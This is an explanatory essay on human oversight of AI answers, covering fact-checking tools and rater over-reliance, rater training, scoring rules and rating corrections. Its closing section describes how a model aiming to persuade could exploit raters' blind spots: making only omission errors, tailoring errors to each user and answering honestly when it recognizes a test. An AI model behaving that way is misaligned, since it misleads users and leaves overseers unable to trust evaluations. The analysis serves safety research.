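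The 80% and 60% are invented, and none of these studies varied the time limit while people rated AI answers. A developer could measure the real figures in a pilot where raters judge 200 answers of known correctness under each limit, with different raters for each. This would take 10 hours at 3 minutes per answer and 100 hours at 30 minutes, or 11% of the budget in total. Two hundred answers per limit would be enough to distinguish an accuracy of 60% from one of 80%. The developer should report the results for right and wrong answers separately.

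## Fact-checking tools and what they should show the rater

Raters with half an hour per item may spend most of it looking for the right source. An automatic fact-checker can do that search for them and can also give a verdict on whether the answer is right. Experiments suggest that the sources usually help, but that raters who see a wrong verdict often do worse than raters with no tool.

### From a sentence to a verdict

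Google DeepMind built such a checker for an experiment that Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Suppose an AI answer calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C. The checker works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into claims, here that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a large share of what people need each day.
2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
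3. It selects word-for-word quotations. One gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg, and another gives the content of 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg.
4. It explains what the quotations imply for each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence is the share of the remaining runs that reached that verdict.

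A developer can show raters all of this output or only parts of it. In the paper's strawberry example, the verdict is "accurate" with 95% confidence. But a third quotation gives a range of 5 to 50 mg of vitamin C per 100 g of fresh strawberries, which the checker's explanation omits. A rater would have to read the quotations to see that 100 g of some strawberries supplies only an eighth of the daily need.

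### Ten groups of raters

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. Crowd raters working without the tool were right 75.1% of the time, and the AI checker was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of crowd raters was right 71.3% of the time. The main comparison used these 280 sentences because people could still improve on the checker's accuracy there.

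The researchers compared ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. All raters could search the web themselves. One group had no tool, and eight saw different parts of the checker's output. The tenth saw two complete write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The table shows the accuracy of five of these groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Checker's verdict right | Checker's verdict wrong |
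|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Everything except confidence | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing write-ups | 64.9% | no reliable change | no reliable change |

(The paper does not state the 45%, but it follows from the rest of the row and the checker's 60.5% accuracy.)

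Jain and colleagues measured two ways of misusing the fact-checking tool. Over-reliance is how much less accurate raters with the tool are than raters without it on sentences where the tool's verdict is wrong. Under-reliance is how often raters are wrong when the tool's verdict is right. Raters who saw everything except confidence had the least under-reliance, at 14%, but their over-reliance was about 16 percentage points. Raters who saw quotations showed no over-reliance, but they misjudged 21% of the sentences that the tool got right.

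All three displays that combined the overall verdict with reasoning or a confidence score caused over-reliance, even though they warned raters in several places that the information could be misleading. Accuracy on these sentences also fell somewhat when raters saw the verdict alone, but that drop could be due to chance.

Paying raters extra for accuracy did not prevent it either. The researchers offered some groups a bonus, equal to their hourly pay, for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among raters without the tool, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the checker got wrong from about 61% to 67%. But when both groups could earn the bonus, raters who saw the verdict and reasoning still did much worse on those sentences than raters without the tool.

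The quotations seem to have helped because the relevant sentences were already picked out for raters. Slowing down alone doesn't explain the benefit, since raters who saw only search results took the longest and gained almost nothing.

The evidence that verdicts do harm is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. If quotations made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 67.3% and 73.3% would still appear by chance about 2% of the time. That would be fairly convincing for a single comparison, but the researchers compared nine displays with the unaided group, and one of nine is quite likely to look good by luck. Over-reliance as large as that caused by the verdict with reasoning would appear by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

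### Which sentences need a person

Showing raters the verdict and reasoning helped on some sentences and hurt on others, so its overall effect depends on how often the checker is right. Suppose that raters' accuracy after right and wrong verdicts stays as it was in the experiment, while the checker's own accuracy varies:

| Checker's accuracy | Raters with quotations | Raters with everything except confidence | Checker alone |
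|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 70% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 76% | 75% |
| 90% | 78% | 82% | 90% |

Showing raters quotations is the best choice until the checker is right about 74% of the time. Between about 74% and 76%, showing them the checker's verdict is best, and above that the developer would do better to use the verdict without a rater. The calculation is rough, because raters' accuracy would also change with the difficulty of the sentences, but it suggests that a checker accurate enough for its verdicts to help these raters is usually accurate enough to replace them.

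Jain and colleagues followed this logic in combining the checker with human raters. They accepted the checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people. The scheme was right on 89.3% of all 1,918 sentences when it used the majority vote of raters who had no tool, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone. It reached 91.3% in a follow-up that showed raters quotations and collected more ratings per sentence. The majority vote was right on about 237 of the 280 sentences in the follow-up, up from about 200 when raters had no tool.

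The 91.3% is probably a little too high. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on. They also opened the follow-up to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the raters given quotations had more practice than the raters they were compared with. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

### Practice changes the answer

A later wave of the experiment avoided the second problem by running four groups at the same time, all drawn from the same pool of raters, who were by then more experienced. Raters without the tool were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. They were right on 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences.

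Quotations no longer made a reliable difference on the difficult sentences. Raters who saw the full display, including the verdict and confidence, were right only 70.0% of the time, reliably worse than raters with no tool. The combined scheme reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with quotations, so much of the improvement that had seemed to come from quotations may have come from practice. The researchers conclude that developers will have to keep adjusting what the tool shows as raters improve.

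The full display also made a majority vote less useful. The paper's figures imply that voting raised unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to about 78%, while accuracy with the full display stayed at about 70%. We would expect this if raters who saw the same wrong verdict made the same mistake. During RLHF, such a tool would turn some of the raters' random errors into errors they all share.

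### Explanations against passages

An older experiment found a similar pattern. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Some workers saw ten Wikipedia passages, and others saw an explanation by ChatGPT, which was correct on about 78% of the claims.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
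|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Explanations were popular with good reason. People needed about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with passages, and their overall accuracy was about the same (74% and 73%). But people who read the explanations would have been more accurate if they had accepted ChatGPT's answer every time. Adding the passages did not reliably correct people's over-reliance on the explanations, although they took the time to read the passages. Showing explanations for both sides did reduce it, but made people less accurate on the claims ChatGPT had got right.

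Each group had only 16 people, and the model is long out of date. When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT labeled a claim about a burial in New York false and then described the burial. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would give raters fewer clues that an explanation is wrong.

A more recent study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, shows how overall accuracy can hide the damage. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI explanation.

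The groups' accuracy did not differ reliably (85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%). But people accepted 71.5% of the details with the full article and 64.7% with the paragraphs, compared with 86.5% with explanations. These figures imply that they accepted about 26%, 19% and 60% of the incorrect details, respectively. The explanation group made up for its missed errors by rejecting hardly any correct details, while the paragraph group rejected about one in six.

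This was a harsh test of explanations, because the researchers told participants that the AI would check each detail but instructed it to justify every detail, right or wrong. When a detail was a list or a summary, people did best with the full article rather than three paragraphs, perhaps because the paragraphs can easily leave out something that matters.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found no clear harm from adding explanations to an AI's verdicts. In the study, 208 people saw an AI's verdict on each of eight claims, with two source documents one click away. They accepted 39% of wrong verdicts when the AI justified them and 36% when it gave no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. The justifications did make people less likely to open every document (57%, compared with 83% of those who saw no explanation). But every group saw a verdict,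 so the study measures only the effect of adding an explanation and cannot show whether people would have done better without a verdict.

Having sources available is not always enough. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet some still over-relied on a chatbot's answers. Some checked an answer by asking the chatbot that had given it.

A tool's verdicts can be worth showing when it is much more accurate than the people using it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing cases in which a court may rule against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. The assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every legal requirement they checked. Reviewers followed some of its wrong recommendations but gained more from the correct ones.

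The combined scheme has proved harder to reproduce. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions from several fields, with crowd raters and the model GPT-5-mini. Sending people the questions the model was least certain about raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was too similar on right and wrong answers to identify those questions. DeepMind's scheme worked partly because its checker's confidence was a good guide to the checker's accuracy.

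The researchers also showed people the model's two likeliest answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least sure. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. People did no worse than they had without help, so this isn't over-reliance by DeepMind's definition, although the researchers describe it that way.

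### Material for a judgment, or a replacement for it

When a fact-checking tool gives a verdict, it answers the question that the rater is supposed to answer. The rater can accept the verdict in a second, while checking it may take minutes, and an explanation makes accepting it feel reasonable. If the tool shows a quotation instead, the rater still has to decide whether a figure such as 58.8 mg is a lot, and may notice that another source gives a different one.

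Irons and colleagues connect this to older research on automation. Machines that gather information tend to improve people's performance, but machines that recommend decisions can make people less attentive and less able to notice when a recommendation is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a DeepMind paper, likewise warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

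Quotations can also help when the checker's verdict is wrong. If the checker finds the right page but misreads it, the rater can still read the quoted passage correctly. This may be why raters with quotations did no worse than unaided raters on the sentences the checker got wrong. But Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the verdict was right, without separating sound quotations from misleading ones, so their results do not show how raters would cope with misleading quotations.

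A developer who wants to use a checker's verdicts could show them only after raters have given their own. DeepFact's specialists worked this way, but they also saw the checker's evidence. Nobody has compared showing the checker's verdict before and after ordinary raters give theirs in DeepMind's task.

### Tools for AI raters

AI models that rate answers can use the same tools. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave AI raters a web-based fact-checker and a tool for running code. The raters then chose the better answer in pairs where the researchers knew which one was correct.

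On long factual answers with planted errors, the fact-checker raised a simple AI rater's accuracy from 63% to 81%. Non-expert human raters scored about 77% when they did not declare a tie. But the AI rater reached 78% without tools when a more detailed prompt told it to write its own answer before judging. Adding the tools to that prompt raised its accuracy only to 80%, so the prompt alone provided most of the benefit.

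Running code made a bigger difference. On difficult programming problems, the AI rater with the detailed prompt was right 38% of the time, which is worse than chance, apparently because it preferred the style of the incorrect AI-written programs. With code execution, it was right 72% of the time. Results on hard mathematics were mixed. On easy programming problems, which AI raters already judged almost perfectly, the tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points.

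Findeis and colleagues examined 30 mistakes the AI rater made on other kinds of question and found that it had picked the wrong tool in nine. For instance, it checked the facts in a reply when it should have judged whether the model was right to refuse the request. A fact-checker can therefore distract a rater from other qualities that matter in an answer.

### What a search cannot settle

A fact-checker that splits an answer into claims and judges each one can miss what the answer leaves out. It could correctly mark every sentence in the two answers about male baldness as true and still miss that both left out genetics. DeepMind's experiment couldn't measure this problem because raters judged one sentence at a time.

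Checking claims separately can also miss bad reasoning. If a tool had confirmed every figure in the answer about open-access journals, it could even have made the faulty argument more convincing. Someone still has to check whether the conclusion follows from the claims, because searching for sources doesn't show this.

Some claims have no source that supports or contradicts them, and checkers often handle these badly. DeepMind's checker could return "unsupported" or "disputed", but its overall verdict on every test sentence was "accurate" or "inaccurate". In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of how people check articles that rely on data, the automatic checker returned "unverifiable" in only one of 79 verdicts, and never for the claim that the researchers had chosen because nobody could verify it. *OpenReward* (2025) instructs its AI judge to stop searching after two failed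 attempts and reason its way to a decision, much as a rater without a tool would.

How a checker treats missing evidence matters even more when its verdict is the training reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a reward of 1 if the checker found no contradiction between the model's answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. This cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 39%. But under this rule, an answer can earn the full reward even if it includes invented details that no document mentions. The researchers reduced this risk by dropping questions for which they found fewer than three documents, so the model didn't practice on the questions where made-up answers are hardest to detect.

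## Training raters and calibrating their judgments

DeepMind's raters became more accurate with practice, even without a tool. Developers can also train raters deliberately, and they often call this "calibration". The word covers three procedures that affect ratings differently.

Some people use "calibration" to mean teaching raters a shared standard for what makes an answer good. This mainly reduces noise in the ratings, because raters stop applying their own differing standards. It reduces the weight they give to style only if they also learn to catch errors in well-written answers, or to give less credit for confidence and length.

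In statistics, calibration means that a rater's stated confidence matches how often the rater is right. Better confidence reports help the developer see which verdicts are weak, but they don't change the verdicts, so the style weight and the noise stay the same.

Developers can also correct ratings statistically after collecting them. Correcting for length or confidence reduces how much style affects the reward, and giving unreliable raters less influence reduces the noise.

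### Teaching a shared standard

Much of the evidence on shared standards comes from research on job appraisals. In frame-of-reference training, a trainer defines the qualities to rate and shows examples of good and poor performance. Trainees then rate a practice case, compare their scores with experts' scores, and discuss the differences. For AI answers, a practice case could include a confident answer with the wrong dose of a medicine and a hesitant answer with the right dose.

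*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) pooled more than four times as many studies as an earlier review and found that this training makes ratings more accurate. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) gives the average gain as 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.83 in the earlier review. If accuracy is normally distributed, a gain of 0.50 puts the average trained rater ahead of about 69% of untrained ones. One of the measures that improved most was how closely raters' rankings of people matched the experts'. That is encouraging for RLHF, which mostly uses raters' choices of the better answer. But these studies generally define accuracy as closeness to experts' scores, so trainees would also learn any bias the experts had.

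Simply warning raters about common biases seems to work less well. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that such warnings can reduce the biases but also make ratings less accurate. In their own experiments, with 85 students and 42 employees, people who learned about biases did better on a test about them. But people who had received every kind of training in the study gave the ratings of task performance closest to the experts'.

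Under the rating formula, a warning about length could backfire by making raters mark long answers down. Suppose that longer answers tend to be better (a correlation of +0.6) and that raters start with a style weight of 1. Best-of-16 selection then raises correctness by 1.38 units. If the warning shifts the style weight to −0.5, the gain falls to 0.96.

Agreement and accuracy can also depend on different parts of the training. *Rater training*, an experiment with a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used, found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and that feedback on them improved it further. Teaching raters the standard made them agree more but did not make them more accurate. A developer who judges a training course by how well raters agree afterwards could therefore choose one that does not improve their accuracy.

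Results are weaker for examiners who assess medical skills. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found inconsistent effects. In one study from 1980, examiners scored videos of students examining patients, and some then received up to two and a half hours of training. When the examiners scored the same videos again two months later, the training had not significantly improved their agreement. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, a study of surgical skill assessments, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training and found no significant improvement. With so few surgeons, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

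Some trained examiners in Thampy's review only became stricter. In RLHF, a rater who becomes equally strict towards every answer will still choose the same answer from each pair, so the training data won't change. If raters approve or reject single answers, stricter raters catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. When training helped, it helped most with borderline performances. A convincing wrong answer may not look borderline, so this kind of training might not help raters catch it.

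### Three short trainings

Clark, August and colleagues tried to train raters of AI text in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021). They asked crowd workers whether a person or GPT-3 had written short stories, news articles and recipes, but did not ask whether the texts were correct. Untrained workers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

The researchers then gave new groups of workers one of three short trainings:

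| Training | What workers received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | The basic task | 50% |
| Instructions | Advice to look for repetition and factual problems, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style | 52% |
| Examples | Three practice texts, with the answer and an explanation after each guess | 55% |
| Comparison | Three practice pairs, each with one human and one machine text, followed by the answer and an explanation | 53% |

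Only the examples produced a statistically significant improvement overall, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The result fits the job appraisal research, since the examples combined practice with feedback. But three practice texts make a very short course, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a longer one could achieve.

The examples changed what people paid attention to. Comments about form, such as grammar and tone, fell from 47% to 33% of the total, while comments about content rose from 25% to 50%. This shift should lower the style weight, but people's accuracy in identifying the author rose by only five points. Their confidence rose more, with "definitely" chosen in about 65% of answers, up from 50%. A short course can therefore make raters more overconfident.

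### Physicians who had taken the course

Bad advice from an AI can still mislead people who have taken a longer course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

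Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary medical references. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

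| Measure | Advice without planted errors | Errors planted in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the reasoning score on those cases must have fallen by about 28 points, because the average also includes three cases without errors.

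Because every physician had taken the course, the trial shows how vulnerable they remained afterward but not whether the course helped. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference does not establish over-reliance. The group given sound advice may have scored higher partly because that advice helped.

### Paying for honest confidence

If training leaves raters vulnerable, a developer can still try to identify doubtful ratings. Asking raters how sure they are isn't enough. Shekar's participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and DeepFact's specialists were highly confident even though they misjudged many of the hidden claims.

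A developer can encourage honest reports by paying raters according to both their confidence and their accuracy. Let p be the rater's stated chance of being right, and let x be 1 if the verdict turns out to be right and 0 if it is wrong. One suitable payment is:

payment = 1 − (p − x)²

A payment rule is called a proper scoring rule if raters expect to earn the most by reporting their true belief. Under one such rule, with a maximum payment of 1, a rater who is 60% sure and says 60% receives 0.84 if right and 0.64 if wrong. The expected payment is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76. If the same rater claims 100%, the payment is 1 if right and nothing if wrong, so the expected payment is only 0.60.

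Many rules that look sensible do not have this property. Suppose the payment fell in direct proportion to the gap between p and x, without squaring it. The same rater would then earn the most by claiming certainty:

| Stated confidence | Expected payment, squared gap | Expected payment, plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

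Under the squared rule, a rater's average loss from exaggerating grows with the square of the exaggeration, so small exaggerations cost little. If the maximum payment is 10 cents per item, a rater who is 60% sure loses only 0.4 cents on average by claiming 80%. The rule rewards honesty but can't correct a sincere mistake, so a rater who wrongly believes they are right 90% of the time will still report 90%.

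### Known-answer items with feedback

To correct that mistake, raters need to learn how often they are right. Developers can show them by hiding known-answer items, like DeepFact's, among the ordinary ones. After a few dozen, a developer might tell a rater, "When you said 90%, you were right 60% of the time." The payment rule can also only be applied to these items, because x is unknown for the rest. With 40 items at one confidence level, the margin of error is about 15 points, which is small enough to distinguish 60% from 90% but not from 70%.

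Developers already use known-answer items to check raters' work. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, trained in-house raters scored an average of 91% on 210 such items. The researchers also removed anyone who repeatedly failed separate attention checks. The reference answers came from a more experienced team that used the same guidelines, so the 91% measures agreement with that team, and an error shared by both groups would be marked correct.

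The choice of items also determines what a developer can learn from them. Suppose that raters compare right answers with wrong ones, and that the wrong answer sounds more confident in half of the pairs. Before training, raters choose the right answer 80% of the time when it sounds more confident and 50% of the time when it sounds less confident. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these invented figures mean that style and correctness have equal weight. The same formula then gives the expected results of different kinds of training:

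| Effect of training | Right answer sounds more confident | Wrong answer sounds more confident | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Halves the noise | 94% | 50% | 72% |
| Halves the style weight | 74% | 59% | 66% |
| Doubles sensitivity to errors | 89% | 67% | 78% |

Training that halves the noise raises average accuracy more than training that halves the style weight, but it leaves raters no better than chance on confident wrong answers. Selection strengthens these errors, so a developer should report the two halves separately. None of the rater-training studies described here did this with AI answers.

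### Sending unsure ratings for a closer check

When raters' confidence is well calibrated, a developer can send specialists the ratings most likely to be wrong. Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers. They are 90% sure about 600 and 60% sure about the other 400, and they are right at those rates, so about 780 of their judgments are correct. If specialists who are right 85% of the time rejudge the 400 less certain answers, the total rises to about 880. If they rejudge 400 answers chosen at random, it rises to only about 808.

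Raters' confidence reports help a developer choose which answers to check only if raters are more confident in the judgments they are more likely to get right. A rater who is right 60% of the time and says "60%" about every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the rater's reports don't distinguish easier judgments from harder ones.

Even in the good case, 60 of the 600 verdicts that raters were sure about are wrong, and no specialist reviews them. These 60 are likely to include the most convincing errors. A developer should also send specialists a random sample of the confident ratings, to check whether raters who say they are 90% sure are still right 90% of the time after the model has changed.

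Training could also use raters' confidence directly, by having the reward model learn to reproduce the rater's stated probability instead of only the rater's choice. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.41 points between two answers' scores, and a 90% preference to a gap of 2.20. Hesitant choices would then influence the model less, but confident mistakes would still influence it a great deal.

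### Subtracting the effect of style

A developer could correct a reward model with the style term that LMSYS adds to the Bradley–Terry formula. While fitting the model to raters' choices, the developer adds b·z to the difference between the two answers' scores, where z is the difference in the answers' lengths, so that this term can account for the raters' preference for longer answers. The developer then leaves the term out during reinforcement learning, so the language model isn't rewarded for length alone.

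But like LMSYS's coefficient, the fitted b also includes the value of any extra content in longer answers, so removing b also removes credit for that content.

The earlier rating formula shows how much this can matter. Its estimated style effect is b + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between style and correctness, because the estimate credits style with any correctness that comes with it. Subtracting the estimate gives these gains in correctness from best-of-16 selection, with a noise SD of 1:

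| Style weight b | Correlation ρ | Gain without correction | Gain after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.02 | +1.25 |
| 1 | +0.6 | +1.38 | +0.88 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.19 | +0.88 |

The correction helps when style is uninformative, and it reverses the damage when raters strongly favor a misleading style. But when longer answers really are better, it removes more than a third of the gain. A developer could avoid some of this loss by estimating b from pairs that differ in style but have the same content. Items with known answers could also help, since they let the developer hold correctness constant in the calculation.

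Correcting an AI judge to match human preferences would leave in place any bias that people share. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) notes that AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic test, has a version that adjusts for AI judges' preference for long answers. The paper argues that if the aim is to match people, such corrections should be relative to human preferences. If people also prefer long answers more than they should, that part of the AI judge's bias would remain.

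### Learning which raters to trust

Another kind of correction adjusts for the rater instead of the answer. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each rater's reliability while training a model on their labels, without any known-answer items. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(label) = β · P_model(label) + (1 − β) / K

Here β is the rater's reliability, from 0 to 1, and K is the number of possible labels. Training adjusts β and the model together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

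Suppose a comment can be labelled toxic, neutral or healthy, and a rater chooses "neutral" when the model gives that label a 3% chance. If the rater's β is 0.2, the formula treats the label as almost certainly a guess, and the label has only about 2% of the influence on the model that it would have in ordinary training. If β is 0.9, it has about 45%. Even a reliable rater therefore loses influence when they contradict a confident model.

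Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on real crowd labels. On three datasets where the quality of raters varied widely, it beat the best available alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. In one version of a task about personal attacks on Wikipedia, where each comment had only one label, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.4%, compared with 96.3% for a model trained on the correct labels. On a fourth dataset, where the raters were about equally good, the method made almost no difference.

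These tests favored the method because the researchers deliberately combined the most and least accurate raters. The tests also used small models and fixed sets of labels, whereas RLHF trains models to write open-ended answers. Reliability is hardest to estimate when there are only two labels, as in a choice between answers A and B. In one simulated two-label test, the method estimated a reliability of only 0.28 for a rater who was right 90% of the time, although it still ranked that rater above the others.

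The method can sort good raters from bad ones because careless raters make different mistakes from one another. In the simulations, it could identify one reliable rater among several who were usually wrong. But if most raters prefer the same confident error, the model will learn to predict that preference, and a rater who rejects the error will look unreliable. The method could then give less weight to the one person who was right. Including items with known answers would give the developer a chance to notice the problem.

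### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer could also drop raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found such contradictions in two public datasets, as they report in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request that meant much the same.

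In PluriHarms, such contradictions did not average out as ordinary rating noise would. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13.19 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. For 18.6% of requests, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful.

The new verdicts are not necessarily better. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale, since a person who rates almost every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Many of the requests also have no agreed correct harm rating, so removing raters may change whose standard counts without making the ratings more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

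Consistency checks also miss raters who misunderstand the task in the same way every time. A rater may take "helpful" to mean informative when the developer meant emotionally supportive. That rater could still give each item the same score whenever it is repeated, so the developer would have to ask raters how they interpret the word.

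## Why a model that aims to persuade can get past better raters

Expertise, time, tools and training can all reduce the share of errors that raters miss, and under blind selection this usually makes the model better. But if a model is deliberately trying to persuade raters and can tell which errors they tend to miss, it can make only those errors. The raters' average performance on a typical mix of errors then no longer protects the developer.

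### One gap in ten

Suppose raters of medical answers encounter ten equally common kinds of error and miss each kind half the time. Nine are errors like wrong doses, invented studies and arithmetic slips. In the tenth kind, every sentence is true but the answer leaves out something vital, such as the bleeding risk of taking ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin. A training course cuts the miss rates for the first nine kinds to 5% but leaves the tenth at 50%. The average miss rate falls from 50% to 9.5%.

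A persuasive model that exploited this gap would make only errors of omission, and half of its wrong answers would still pass. A developer who tested the raters on all ten kinds of error would probably still be very pleased with the results.

| Raters | Average miss rate | Wrong answers that a persuader gets approved |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 50% | 50% |
| After the course | 9.5% | 50% |
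| After a course that improves all ten kinds equally | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The uneven course also gives a model more to gain from learning which errors its raters miss. Before the course, raters approved half of a model's wrong answers, whichever errors it made. Afterward, they approve 9.5% if the model errs at random, but still 50% if it makes only the kind of errors they catch least often.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard than average accuracy, called soundness. A checker is sound if it rejects every wrong answer from any model of a given type, including one trying to fool it. By that standard, the course did not improve the raters, because their worst miss rate is still 50%.

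To exploit the gap, the persuader must be able to predict what raters check and make the kind of error they are more likely to miss. Some questions leave little room for an omission. If only 40% of questions allow one, and the persuader has to make one of the other errors on the rest, its approval rate falls to 23% (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5%).

The model must also put approval ahead of correctness. Even then, it would usually give the right answer when it had one, as long as raters approve right answers more often than omissions. It has a reason to mislead when it doesn't have the answer, when finding it takes too much work, or when raters hold a mistaken belief and would reject the truth.

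### What intent adds to blind selection

Blind selection exploits the same gap more slowly. Suppose half of the model's answers are correct at the start, trained raters approve 90% of correct answers, and each round of training scales each type of answer's share in proportion to its approval rate.

| | Correct answers | Other nine kinds of error | Omissions | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
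| Start | 50% | 45% | 5% | 10% |
| After one round | 90% | 5% | 5% | 53% |
| After two rounds | 97% | 0.3% | 3% | 92% |

Training has greatly improved the model and made even omissions less common overall, though nearly all the remaining errors are omissions. A developer who looked only at those errors might conclude that the model had learned to exploit its raters, but the model in this calculation has no aim. Correct answers become more common relative to omissions as long as raters approve correct answers more often. If raters shared a misconception and approved only 40% of correct answers on some topic, omissions would become more common relative to correct answers there.

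The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment also fit this pattern, since they often passed raters' simple tests while failing fuller ones. Errors that cluster where raters are weakest at checking therefore aren't enough to show intent.

When the developer fixes a weakness in the raters' checks, a model that aims to persuade could adapt faster than selection would. Suppose that a new checklist cuts the miss rate for omissions to 5%, but raters still miss half of the errors of an eleventh kind, which makes up only one in 1,000 of the model's errors. Each round of selection multiplies the odds of that kind by ten (50% divided by 5%), so it takes three rounds to make up half of the errors, which gives the developer some time to notice. A model that aims to persuade, and had seen the checklist or could guess what was on it, could switch to the eleventh kind in its next answer. It could also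 invent a kind of error that it had never made, which selection cannot do because it only works on errors that the model already makes.

A model that aims to persuade could also tailor its errors to each person, whereas selection on a large pool of ratings favors whatever works on most raters. For example, if a user's question reveals that they don't know which drugs interact with warfarin, the model could leave out a warning about an interaction for them but include it for a pharmacist.

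The developer's own tests might then be misleading, because a persuader that recognized a test could answer honestly during it. Blind selection can also produce a habit of answering honestly on tests if they look different from ordinary questions, but a persuader could recognize a test from clues it had never seen in training.

### What the four remedies still do

A model that aims to persuade has fewer errors to choose from when specialists rate its answers. To get a wrong answer about warfarin past a pharmacist, the model would have to make a mistake that pharmacists miss, perhaps one at the edge of their specialty or one that many of them believe. DeepFact's specialists missed many of the errors hidden in reports on their own fields, even though people from outside those fields had written the errors. A model with detailed knowledge of the field might produce errors that are harder to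 catch.

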